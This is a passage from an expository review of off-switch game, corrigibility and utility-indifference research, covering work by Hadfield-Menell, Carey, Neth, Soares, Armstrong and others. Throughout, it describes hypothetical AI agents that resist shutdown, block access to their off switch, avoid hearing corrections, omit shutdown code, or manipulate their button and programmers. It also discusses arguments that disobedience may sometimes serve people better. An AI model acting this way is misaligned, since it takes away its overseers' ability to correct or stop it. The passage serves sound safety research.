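Theorem 2 needs normally distributed beliefs, which Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered unrealistic. They allowed the robot to have any beliefs about $U$, and they gave the person one error rate for good actions and another for bad ones. If the person wrongly stops a good action with probability $e_{\text{stop}}$ and wrongly approves a bad one with probability $e_{\text{pass}}$, waiting is worth

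$$(1-e_{\text{stop}})\,G-e_{\text{pass}}\,L.$$

It is better than acting when $(1-e_{\text{pass}})L>e_{\text{stop}}\,G$, which means that the losses the person prevents outweigh the gains they throw away.

So the two kinds of mistake have very different effects on a confident robot. For the robot that is 99% sure, $G$ is 9.9 and $L$ is 0.1. It still does better to wait for a person who misses half of the bad actions but never stops a good one, since waiting is worth 9.85 and acting 9.8. If the person catches every bad action but wrongly stops 2% of the good ones, the robot does better to act, because waiting is worth only about 9.7. A person who approves everything gives the robot no reason to bypass them but protects no one. For a designer who wants the robot to keep deferring, false alarms are the more serious problem, although missed bad actions do the actual harm.

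Wängberg and colleagues describe an erring person as someone who minimises utility with some probability. Benavoli and colleagues object that this is counterintuitive, since people who make mistakes aren't trying to make things worse. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because when there are only two options, picking the wrong one is the same as picking the one with the lowest utility, whatever the reason.

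A more serious problem is that Wängberg and colleagues present their formula as valid for arbitrary patterns of error, but it requires an error rate that does not depend on how much is at stake. Noisy choice, the error pattern in the original paper, does not meet this condition. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and a person wrongly stops half of the small ones and none of the large ones. They stop a quarter of the good actions on average, so the formula predicts that waiting preserves three quarters of the average gain of 10, or 7.5. It actually preserves 9.75, because the person only stops good actions worth 1. If people are more careful when more is at stake, the formula underestimates how well they supervise.

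### When obedience is worse than judgement

A robot that refuses to defer has not necessarily gone wrong. Most people would want a self-driving car to ignore a toddler's orders. Smitha Milli and three of the off-switch paper's four authors took up this question in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders. The robot tries to infer the person's preferences from all the orders so far, and decides each time whether to obey.

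Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. If the person sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that acts on its estimate of their preferences can serve them better by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes can eventually gain more from such a robot, but the gain takes longer because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

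This assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that the person cared about. A hotel-booking robot, for example, might know about price and location but not noise. Such robots obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots given extra features that the person didn't care about were more obedient, and still did better than one that always obeyed. The researchers also tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while checking how often it would have followed a person's first order if it had relied on its own model. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

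Even a person who never makes a mistake may be the wrong one to decide if the robot knows something they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

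| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code earns −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it earns 2. The pair then earns 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code does little harm on the wrong version. This is the best policy, and it bypasses the user half the time even though the user is perfectly rational. Russell is one of the paper's authors.

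People are also more likely to make mistakes when the robot's proposals are longer. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, argue that people can judge a single action fairly well but not a plan with many steps and branches, so a robot should become more willing to disregard them as its plans grow. It could ask about one small step at a time, but each question takes up someone's attention. A household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up each mug would be safe but nearly useless, so a robot that takes the burden of interruptions into account does best by skipping some of the questions.

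Freedman and Gleave found another problem when the game lasts for many rounds. If a person rejects the first of two possible actions by telling the robot to shut down, the robot learns only that this action was bad. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action. They solve this by letting the person also answer "wait", so that "shut down" means neither action is good. They add that the robots in their examples mostly fail in a fairly harmless way, by pausing or asking again, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected.

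### What the authors claimed

"The Off-Switch Game" makes limited claims. Its abstract says that uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs, and its conclusion calls such systems a promising area for research. The authors compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model of many more complicated situations, and say they expect their game's main insight to carry over. They also name a limitation unrelated to human error. In their game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, use those sources to learn about $U$, and then decide for itself.

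Short versions of the result tend to omit its conditions. In a 2016 article for Scientific American, Russell wrote that an uncertain robot "actually benefits from being switched off". Russell (2017) included the assumption of rationality in his slides, but as a plain statement that people will switch the robot off only if that leads to better outcomes. In a later talk, Russell (2019) shortened the theorem to "robot is provably beneficial", and he used the same words in a 2020 lecture. A speaker can add the conditions aloud, but somebody who remembered only the slide would believe much more than the paper proves.

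Critics have sometimes overstated the claim too. Neth's abstract describes the game as one in which AI agents "always defer" to humans, although the original paper has a section on when they don't. Neth does mention in the introduction that the result depends on assumptions. Gleave wrote that, as far as he knew, the original paper's authors never believed they had solved the problem for robots with mistaken beliefs.

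Neth argues persuasively that deferring most of the time is not enough. If the aim is a robot that is *provably* beneficial, one failure to defer could be too many, since some actions are irreversible. There is also little reason to think that failures would be rare, because people often misreport what they want, even to themselves. A defender can answer that a robot with accurate beliefs overrules people only when it expects this to be better for them, as the car does with the toddler. The strength of that answer depends on how accurate the robot's beliefs about its owner are, including its beliefs about how often the owner is wrong.

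## The dispute over the robot's beliefs in the off-switch game

The robot's incentive to defer in the off-switch game is an average over what it believes the action might be worth, so Theorem 1 proves only that waiting is best by the robot's own estimate. Waiting is reliably good for the owner only if that estimate is sensible. The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the action only by asking, that the owner knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and that the robot wants to hear the answer. Critics have attacked each of these assumptions.

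### A bug in the robot's values

The off-switch game is part of a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot pursues a person's goals while inferring them from the person's behavior. The designers write a formula for the person's preferences with some values left unknown, and the robot estimates those values. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the formula contains a mistake.

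In Carey's scenario, the robot doesn't know a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta=0$ and −50 if $\theta=1$. The person knows $\theta$ and tells the robot what to do. The robot has the right formula nine times in ten. Otherwise a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth $2+52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. The robot doesn't consider that its formula might be wrong.

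The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It learns nothing from an order to play safe. It assumes that people order what is best for them apart from rare slips, and by its formula the risky action is always best, so it treats the order as a slip. In one case out of twenty, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which lowers the person's average payoff by $0.05\times50=2.5$. With the best possible orders, all the other cases together add 1.45, so the person loses 1.05 on average by using the robot.

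Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore changes nothing. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects at least 2 from acting. It sees no possible loss from acting, so $L=0$ and its incentive to defer, $\min\{L,G\}$, is zero even if it believes its supervisor is perfect. If it thinks the supervisor might make mistakes, the incentive is negative.

Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the robot to shut down when told. The person can then order the safe action and press the switch if the robot does anything else. This earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can take a detour where nobody can reach the switch, the faulty robot takes it and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down removes the reason for the detour, but then the working robot also shuts down and is useless.

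A defender can reply that the robot should have doubted its formula. Suppose people give the wrong order one time in 200, and the faulty robot allows a 1% chance that its sign is wrong. When the robot hears "play safe", it considers a slip by the person about as likely as a wrong sign with $\theta=1$. The risky action is worth 28 on average if the person slipped and −50 if the sign is wrong, which averages to −11, so the robot obeys.

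Designers who anticipate sign errors can protect a robot against them by making it uncertain whether it has one. Carey argues that protecting a robot this way against every mistake would require it to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. A test for mistakes can also be undermined by the mistake it is meant to detect. Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot obey at first while testing how well its model predicts the person's orders. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The person keeps choosing the good action, so the robot's predictions look perfect, and after the test period it performs the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the test and never shut down.

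Carey accepts that an off switch can't work unless some part of the system works correctly, so the disagreement is over how much of it must. Carey would rather rely on a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, in a robot that has no reason to remove it, than on a correct prior and a correct formula. That seems right for an emergency device, though the detour shows that the module isn't enough without the right incentives.

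The prior matters even when the formula has no bugs. Suppose a person who errs 5% of the time says no to two robots. The robot that was 60% sure its action was good is now about 7% sure, while the one that was 99% sure is still 84% sure. Ignoring the person may be sensible if the second robot had good grounds for its confidence. But Neth points out that the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and that specifying a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Benavoli and colleagues leave the effect of the prior on their results to future work.

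### A robot that has finished learning

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch while it consults them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment research group, is the best-known proponent of a more general objection, called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection using the example of a robot that has badly misunderstood its makers.

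Suppose a robot is certain that people want the world filled with either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone reaches for the off switch. The robot concludes that blue was wrong, which leaves two theories that it considers equally likely. An outcome scores 1 if it matches the true theory completely and 0 if it doesn't match at all. Picking one of the two remaining products at random scores 0.5 on average, and so does making half of each. If the robot expects people to score 0.6 without it, it does better to let them switch it off. With a thousand equally likely theories, a guess would score only 0.001 on average, so the robot would do better to allow the shutdown even if it expected people to score only slightly more than that. So far, the robot's uncertainty leads it to accept being switched off, as supporters of this approach hope.

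But the robot can also keep people away from the switch, find out which theory is true and then act on it. This scores nearly 1, minus whatever the robot loses by finding out, and one question may be enough to find out. As in the original game, a robot that knows what its action is worth gains nothing by deferring. A robot that expects to learn this also has a reason to protect itself before it has learned anything.

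Avoiding shutdown may do no harm if the robot is going to learn the truth. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the possibility that a robot that knew its owner's utility function exactly would need no off switch, because it would always do what the owner wants. By the same reasoning, a robot that avoids shutdown while it learns what people want may be serving them well. This defence assumes that the robot's way of learning leads to the right answer. The paperclip robot can't reach the right answer, because it considered only three things people might want, and they wanted none of them.

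The flaw could be less absurd. Astral Codex Ten's author describes spending a day writing and rewriting an article while cursing the keyboard, and asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. A robot that treats whatever people do as evidence of what they enjoy would conclude that the writer has this preference, and would grow more certain after another month of observation. If the writer then reached for the off switch, the robot would have no reason to think its method of interpreting people was at fault.

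Russell objected that this understates the progress made by having a machine learn human values. He argued that someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing down a provably correct algorithm instead of guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he replied that if the rule were imperfect, the robot would still not let people correct it, and that is the only case in which it would need correcting.

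Russell also maintained that the robot would let itself be switched off after all, for the reasons in the original paper, because it would start with a weak prior and converge gradually, staying uncertain for a long time. Whether it defers during that time depends on how else it can learn. For the robot that is 60% sure its action is worth +10 and otherwise expects −10, with an owner who errs 5% of the time, waiting for the owner is worth 5.5. Finding out the truth some other way is worth $6-c$, where $c$ is the value lost in doing so. The robot therefore waits only if $c$ is more than 0.5. Russell's argument is strong early on, when the robot is bad at working out what people want without asking them. It weakens as the robot gets better at this, and Yudkowsky worries most about robots that are good at it.

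So the robot's uncertainty may give developers time to notice a bad learning rule, but it can't be relied on to make the robot accept correction once the robot has finished learning by that rule. Whether anybody could build such a robot is a separate dispute. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to give a system trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, a goal as specific as "make staples if snow is purple, otherwise paperclips". Russell answered that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that programs like AlphaZero are old-fashioned search programs. Yudkowsky conceded the point for precise goals in an artificial environment such as a board game, but not for goals about paperclips in the outside world.

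### A robot that knows things its owner doesn't

Even a robot with the right values and a sound prior can do better by not asking, as the file-deleting assistant did when it ran old code without consulting a perfectly rational user. Garber and colleagues traced this to the robot and the person each having private information. They proved that always deferring is optimal if the robot knows nothing the person doesn't, and that the robot never needs to defer if the person knows nothing the robot doesn't. The first condition holds in the original game, where the owner knows $U$ and the robot has no information the owner lacks.

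It would be natural to conclude that telling the person more makes the robot defer more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code. The assistant sees only the type of code, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

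Suppose the user sees only the first digit of the version number. Running code on version 1.0 or 1.1 loses money on average, so the user agrees only on version 2.0. The assistant does best by asking every time, which earns 1 on average.

Now suppose the user can see the whole version number. If the assistant asks only about code B, the user can refuse on 1.0, where running it would lose 5, and agree on the other two versions. The same rule would give the wrong answer for code A on both 1.0 and 1.1, so the assistant runs code A without asking. The pair then earns $4/3$ on average, compared with at most $7/6$ if the assistant always asked. The pair does better with the better-informed user, even though the assistant asks half as often.

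Making the robot less informed can also make it ask permission less often. In another of their examples, a bug-fixing assistant works for either a novice, who always benefits from its help, or an expert, who benefits only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can tell "few", "some" and "many" bugs apart asks permission unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few.

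The most surprising result is about communication. If the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss. One might expect a little communication to have a smaller effect in the same direction, but Garber and colleagues describe games in which it does the opposite. The robot can be in one of three situations. With no way to signal which, it does best to ask every time. With two signals, it uses them to distinguish the two situations where the person's judgement is most useful, and handles the third by itself. With three signals it can go back to always asking. The third situation can be as common as you like, so adding one signal can take the robot from always asking to almost never asking. (In the example as printed, a robot with two signals could also always ask and do equally well, but a slight change to one payoff breaks the tie.)

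Garber and colleagues argue that a robot that bypasses people only when this gives them the highest payoff is still a concern, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what people care about. For example, a user might mind an assistant running code without permission even if it usually turns out well. The researchers don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice, and a designer might reasonably accept an assistant that skips some questions about deleting files. Still, they show that extra information or communication doesn't reliably make a robot more deferential.

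Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that when a person's choices are noisy, an assistant can have a reason to interfere with what that person sees, for example by hiding information.

### A robot that would rather not hear the answer

Neth examines two assumptions behind the claim that free information never hurts on average. The agent receiving the information must maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities in response to evidence.

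Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. Neth's main example is risk-weighted expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued that it describes many people's preferences better than ordinary expected utility does. Suppose a robot controls the heating in a greenhouse. Leaving the heating on is certain to be worth 0. Switching it off is equally likely to be worth +10 or −30. The owner has an opinion about which, and is right nine times out of ten. If the robot follows the owner's advice, it gains 10 with probability 0.45 and loses 30 with probability 0.05. The expected utility is $4.5-1.5=3$, so a robot that maximizes expected utility would listen.

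A risk-averse robot might start from the worst outcome and weight each improvement by the square of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$-30+0.95^2\times30+0.45^2\times10=-0.9.$$

By this standard, listening to the owner is worse than leaving the heating on. The robot therefore leaves it on and avoids hearing the owner's opinion, because it knows that it would follow that opinion. After hearing "switch it off", it would be 90% sure that this was right and would value doing so at $-30+0.9^2\times40=2.4$. Neth adds that agents without precise probabilities can also avoid information.

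A robot's doubts about its own reasoning can have a similar effect. For the robot that is 99% sure its action is good and has an owner who never errs, acting is worth 9.8, and hearing the answer first is worth 9.9 if the robot responds correctly. If there is a probability $\delta$ that it gets confused and does the reverse of what it should, hearing the answer is worth $9.9-10\delta$, so it prefers not to listen if $\delta$ is above 1%. Neth thinks advanced systems would have such doubts, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction. However, these doubts matter only if the robot decides what to do after hearing the answer. If a "no" cuts the power automatically, the robot's confusion can't affect the result.

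An anonymous referee suggested to Neth that if unusual decision theories make robots dangerous, designers shouldn't use them. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too. Designers could choose to accept that real drawback, but they have less control over whether people give misleading answers. Neth considers building a robot that ignores the possibility of misleading answers, but objects that it would do badly at any task that requires understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

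Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove that robots will defer faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions about the robot's reasoning and its access to people's preferences make a proof possible, but real systems may not meet them. Weaker assumptions cover more systems but don't guarantee deference. Neth doesn't rule out intermediate assumptions that real systems would meet and that would still guarantee deference.

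### Two robots and one owner

A robot's beliefs about other robots also matter. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a company with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by its own AI agent. A manager can stop either campaign, unless its agent launches it without asking. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but makes noisy choices.

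Agrawal and colleagues first give an exact threshold for a single agent. If its beliefs about its action follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $\beta$ measures the manager's noise as before, the agent defers exactly when

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both 1, an agent defers if $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Either agent would therefore ask permission if the other campaign weren't running.

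If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the value of one plus 60% of the other's. Suppose the second agent launches its campaign without asking. If the first agent asks, the manager may run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent values asking at −0.18 and launching at −0.10, so it launches. The second agent reasons similarly. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both launch without asking.

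If the value of running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer alone also defer together. But even a small difference from that sum can change this. If running both brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign expects to add 0.55 once the other is running, which is above the threshold.

The breakdown also depends on the manager making mistakes. A manager who always picked the best option would never run only the second campaign when running both was better. Neither agent could then lose by asking, no matter how pessimistic it was about the other's campaign.

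## Utility indifference and the gap between what was proved and what was wanted

The robot in the off-switch game accepts correction because it expects to learn from it. Utility indifference doesn't require this expectation. It leaves the agent's goal unchanged, however bad, and adds enough utility in the event of a shutdown that the agent has nothing to lose. Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proved in 2010 that this works for a carefully chosen kind of event. Five years later, Armstrong and three colleagues applied a version of the method to a shutdown button. They proved that the agent would give up nothing to affect whether anybody pressed the button, but showed in the same paper that it would still misbehave.

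### A detonator and a random event

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign of rebellion. A capable system would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off, those steps would only complicate its plan, so it would probably skip them and the person could still stop it. One way to make it indifferent is to give being blown up the same utility as a successful rebellion. But designers who could identify rebellion in the utility function would do better to give it a very low utility directly. Armstrong wanted a method that works even if nobody understands the system's goals.

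The method relies on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement, with two possible results. The designers wire the detonator so that the explosives go off if X = 1, which is nearly certain, and nothing happens if X = 0. They then group together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X. For one such group $E$, let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility of its worlds where X = 1, according to the system's original utility function $u$, and let $U(E_0)$ be the average where X = 0. The adjusted function $v$ is the same as $u$ except in worlds where X = 1. There it is

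$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0).$$

Averaging $v$ over the worlds with X = 1 gives $U(E_1)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)=U(E_0)$, which is also the average for X = 0. The system's expected utility is therefore the same for either result, whatever has happened up to X. Evidence that arrives before X can rule out histories, but it can't rule out only one result of X, because both results have the same past. So the expected utilities stay equal whatever the system learns before X, and its decisions before X don't depend on how likely X = 1 is.

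Suppose a machine will make 100 paperclips if it survives and 20 if it blows up, and expects somebody to use the detonator. It could disarm the explosives first, but it would then make ten fewer paperclips. If X = 1 has a probability of 0.999, leaving the explosives alone is worth $0.999\times20+0.001\times100=20.08$ under the original utility function, and disarming them is worth 90. The adjustment adds 80 to the worlds where the machine blows up. Leaving the explosives alone is then worth 100, so the machine doesn't touch them.

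This machine acts as if X = 1 could never happen, although it knows the true probability. In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter pointed out that designers could get the same behaviour by making the system believe that X = 1 is impossible. Armstrong agreed, but preferred to change the system's values, because a system with the false belief might later observe X = 1 or work out that somebody had tampered with its beliefs. The commenter also doubted that the detonator would help much, since the system would still hide its intentions from people who could stop it in other ways. Armstrong conceded that the example wasn't ideal.

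The report gives two reasons why the choice of a quantum measurement matters. The measurement keeps the probability of X = 1 constant, and it prevents the system from discovering in advance that X = 0 can't happen. If the system did discover that, the adjustment would require averaging over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero.

### The lottery objection

Another commenter thought the scheme was broken. Suppose a lottery ticket loses 1 unit of utility with probability 99% and gains 99 with probability 1%, so it is worth nothing on average. An agent that is indifferent to dying buys the ticket and arranges to die if the ticket loses. It then survives only if it has won, so surviving is worth 99. Indifference makes dying worth 99 too, so buying the ticket looks very good to the agent.

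Armstrong first replied that dying with a losing ticket is worth only as much as living with one. The commenter then rebuilt the plan to fit the formal definitions. The agent builds a helper that plays the lottery and tries to kill the agent if the ticket loses. The agent shuts off its senses until midnight, when it learns whether there was an attack. Because it observes nothing before then, the commenter put the winning and losing worlds into one group. In most of that group's worlds without an attack, the ticket won.

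Armstrong answered that the theorem is about the result of X, not about dying. The helper can at most set off the detonator, and by then the ticket has already lost, whether X turns out to be 0 or 1. The compensation for being blown up is therefore the value of surviving with a losing ticket, which is −1. The plan could work only for an agent able to influence the quantum measurement itself. The commenter accepted this and blamed the mistake partly on having defined the groups by what the agent can observe and partly on careless reading of the text around the formulas. Armstrong admitted having forgotten why some of the conditions were there.

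Another objection in that discussion was that designers who can read the utility function can simply check whether it ranks good outcomes above bad ones, and designers who can't read it have nothing to adjust. Armstrong replied that knowing a utility function is very different from knowing what it will lead to. This is a good answer to the first half of the objection. The rule that scores a chess game fits on a page, but nobody can work out the best game by reading it. The second half still stands for a neural network whose goals, if it has any, emerged from training, because nobody can point to the place where $v$ should replace $u$. The report says that the method applies "if we have access to u".

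Even with access, people probably couldn't sort all possible worlds by their histories, and Armstrong warned that leaving this to the AI system could be dangerous. He expected a system that rewrites itself to replace one indifferent utility function with another, but noted that this isn't guaranteed. The system might, for example, increase the value of rebellion in worlds where X never takes place.

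### Replacing the random event with a button

A shutdown button lacks the property on which Armstrong's reply to the lottery objection depended, because an agent can influence whether somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues, who included Armstrong, looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
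3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Nayebi (2026) still uses these five as a definition of corrigibility.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, then acts again. The task is to combine the programmers' two utility functions: $U_N$, which is for normal operation and may contain mistakes, and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down safely.

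The simplest combination gives the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after a press. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and there is an even chance that somebody presses the button. The agent could hide a fault, which would reduce the chance of a press to 10% but also reduce the value of normal operation to 9. If shutting down is worth 2, behaving normally is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times2=6$, and hiding the fault is worth $0.9\times9+0.1\times2=8.3$. If shutting down is worth 20, behaving normally is worth 15. The agent does better by alarming the programmers, which also reduces the value of normal operation to 9 but raises the chance of a press to 90%, and so is worth $0.1\times9+0.9\times20=18.9$. Theorems 1 and 2 of the paper show that, in general, a reward that is too low makes the agent prevent a press and one that is too high makes it cause one. The philosopher Elliott Thornley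 later proved related theorems for a much wider class of agents.

A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example. But the programmers would have to know in advance how well the agent was going to do, and the figure would be wrong as soon as the agent's prospects changed. So Soares and colleagues let the reward depend on the agent's first action, $a$. They define

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody does,}\end{cases}$$

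with the correction term

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};\,a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};\,a].$$

The first part of $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent has already taken its first action, so $f(a)$ is fixed. Its second action then maximises $U_S$, which satisfies the first requirement.

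Theorem 4 describes how the agent chooses its first action. If nobody presses the button, its expected utility is $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$ by definition. If somebody does, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a]+f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a].$$

The two cases are worth the same, so the probability of a press drops out, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a].$$

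The agent therefore prefers whichever action has the higher value on the right-hand side. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* compares this to a casino game in which a player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one. The player should put all the money in the red box, and then has no reason to care how the coin lands.

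### The equipment that nobody can stop

By Theorem 4, the agent won't sacrifice anything it would get without a press in order to make a press more or less likely. That seems to match the second and third requirements. But the equation behind the theorem also implies that the agent breaks the fourth. $U_S$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so before a press the agent doesn't care how well a shutdown would go.

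Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10 under $U_N$, and adding code that stops the machinery when somebody presses the shutdown button lowers this to 9.99. After the button is pressed, $U_S$ is 0 if the machinery stops and −1,000 if it keeps running. Without the code, the correction term is $10-(-1{,}000)=1{,}010$, so a shutdown with runaway machinery is worth $-1{,}000+1{,}010=10$ to the agent. With the code, a safe shutdown is worth 9.99, so the agent leaves the code out. By Theorem 6, it will do this however small the gain in $U_N$ and however bad the result.

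The correction term was supposed to compensate the agent for losing its normal goal, but it also compensates the agent for any damage to its ability to shut down. This conflict is hard to remove, because an agent that behaved exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser before a press, as the fifth requirement seems to ask, would also leave the code out. Telling the agent to preserve the button no matter what would not solve the problem either, because, as Soares and colleagues point out, it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

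### The coin and the mechanical arm

The equation also contains an average over the worlds in which nobody presses the button, and the agent can influence which worlds those are.

Suppose the agent is about to watch a coin toss worth 10 to it on heads and 0 on tails. If it just watches, and the button is independent of the coin, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press}]$ is 10, and the correction term raises the value of a shutdown to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of the toss.

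This is the commenter's lottery plan again, and Armstrong's earlier answer doesn't work here because the agent can control the event. The agent could even stake everything on a one-in-a-million gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. That breaks the third requirement. The second fails too, because if the programmers tended to shut the agent down after what it considered good news, it would have a reason to change that tendency.

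This is compatible with Theorem 4, which rules out accepting a loss to change the probability of a press. The arm involves no loss by the measure the agent uses, because it raises the average over the unpressed worlds. Soares and colleagues had warned, when they first wrote down a formula for manipulation, that it was neither necessary nor sufficient. An agent that takes extra care to make a subagent obedient, and so reassures its programmers, fits the formula even though it manipulates nobody. The formula also fails to cover an agent that manipulates the button with a mechanical arm. The proof is correct, but the formal definition covers only part of what "manipulation" ordinarily means.

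A related problem arises if the compensation isn't updated when the agent learns something new. In the Pedagogical Guide's example, a blue box contains $100 if a covered coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails, and a red box contains $50. A player who can press a button to get the red box instead of the blue one is indifferent at first, but wants to press once the coin is uncovered and shows tails. Soares and colleagues note that an agent that acts many times needs a separate correction for every history. Those corrections would remove the incentive to press after bad news, but not the incentive to set up the arm beforehand.

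Soares and colleagues reported these defects themselves. They state in their abstract that no proposal yet meets all their requirements, and they prove Theorem 6 and work through the coin example. They used the model to study what corrigibility might require and had no plans to attach such buttons to real machines. Even an ideal agent in the model, with a perfectly specified $U_S$ and exact probabilities, builds the arm, so the defects don't come from a poor fit between the model and real systems.

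The physicist Max Tegmark asked one author whether every utility function that makes an agent pursue $U_N$ before a press and $U_S$ afterwards must have these defects. The author replied that it depends on what "pursue $U_N$ before a press" means. If it means choosing the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]$, this fixes every decision the agent makes, so any such function trivially has the same defects. If it means something else, someone has to specify that meaning, and nobody can prove mathematically which meaning people ought to accept.

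### Going back to the random event

The original version of indifference avoids the trick with the arm. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a shutdown signal that travels along a wire. A random event on the wire blocks the signal with a tiny probability, and the agent is indifferent only to whether this event lets the signal through. If the arm presses the button after tails, the compensation is the value of a world where the coin landed tails and the wire happened to block the signal. That value is 0, so building the arm is worth 5, the same as just watching.

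The drawback is that the agent acts as if the wire always blocks the signal. A co-author of the 2015 shutdown paper worked out how somebody could exploit this. The agent makes sure that its button will be pressed, then offers a businessperson a bet. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns. If the wire blocks the signal, the businessperson pays the agent ten times that amount. The businessperson accepts, and the agent almost certainly loses everything.

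Armstrong extended the method from shutdown to changes of goal. If an agent with utility function $u$ receives a signal to adopt $v$, its new utility is $v$, minus what it expects to achieve as measured by $v$, plus what it would have expected to achieve as measured by $u$ if the signal had been blocked. The agent then has no reason to resist or encourage the change, and before the change it behaves as if it will keep $u$ forever. This can be wasteful. For example, if the agent can gain either 3 units of $u$ today or 5 next week, and knows that its goal will change tomorrow, it will pass up the 3 to wait for the 5, which it will no longer want by next week.

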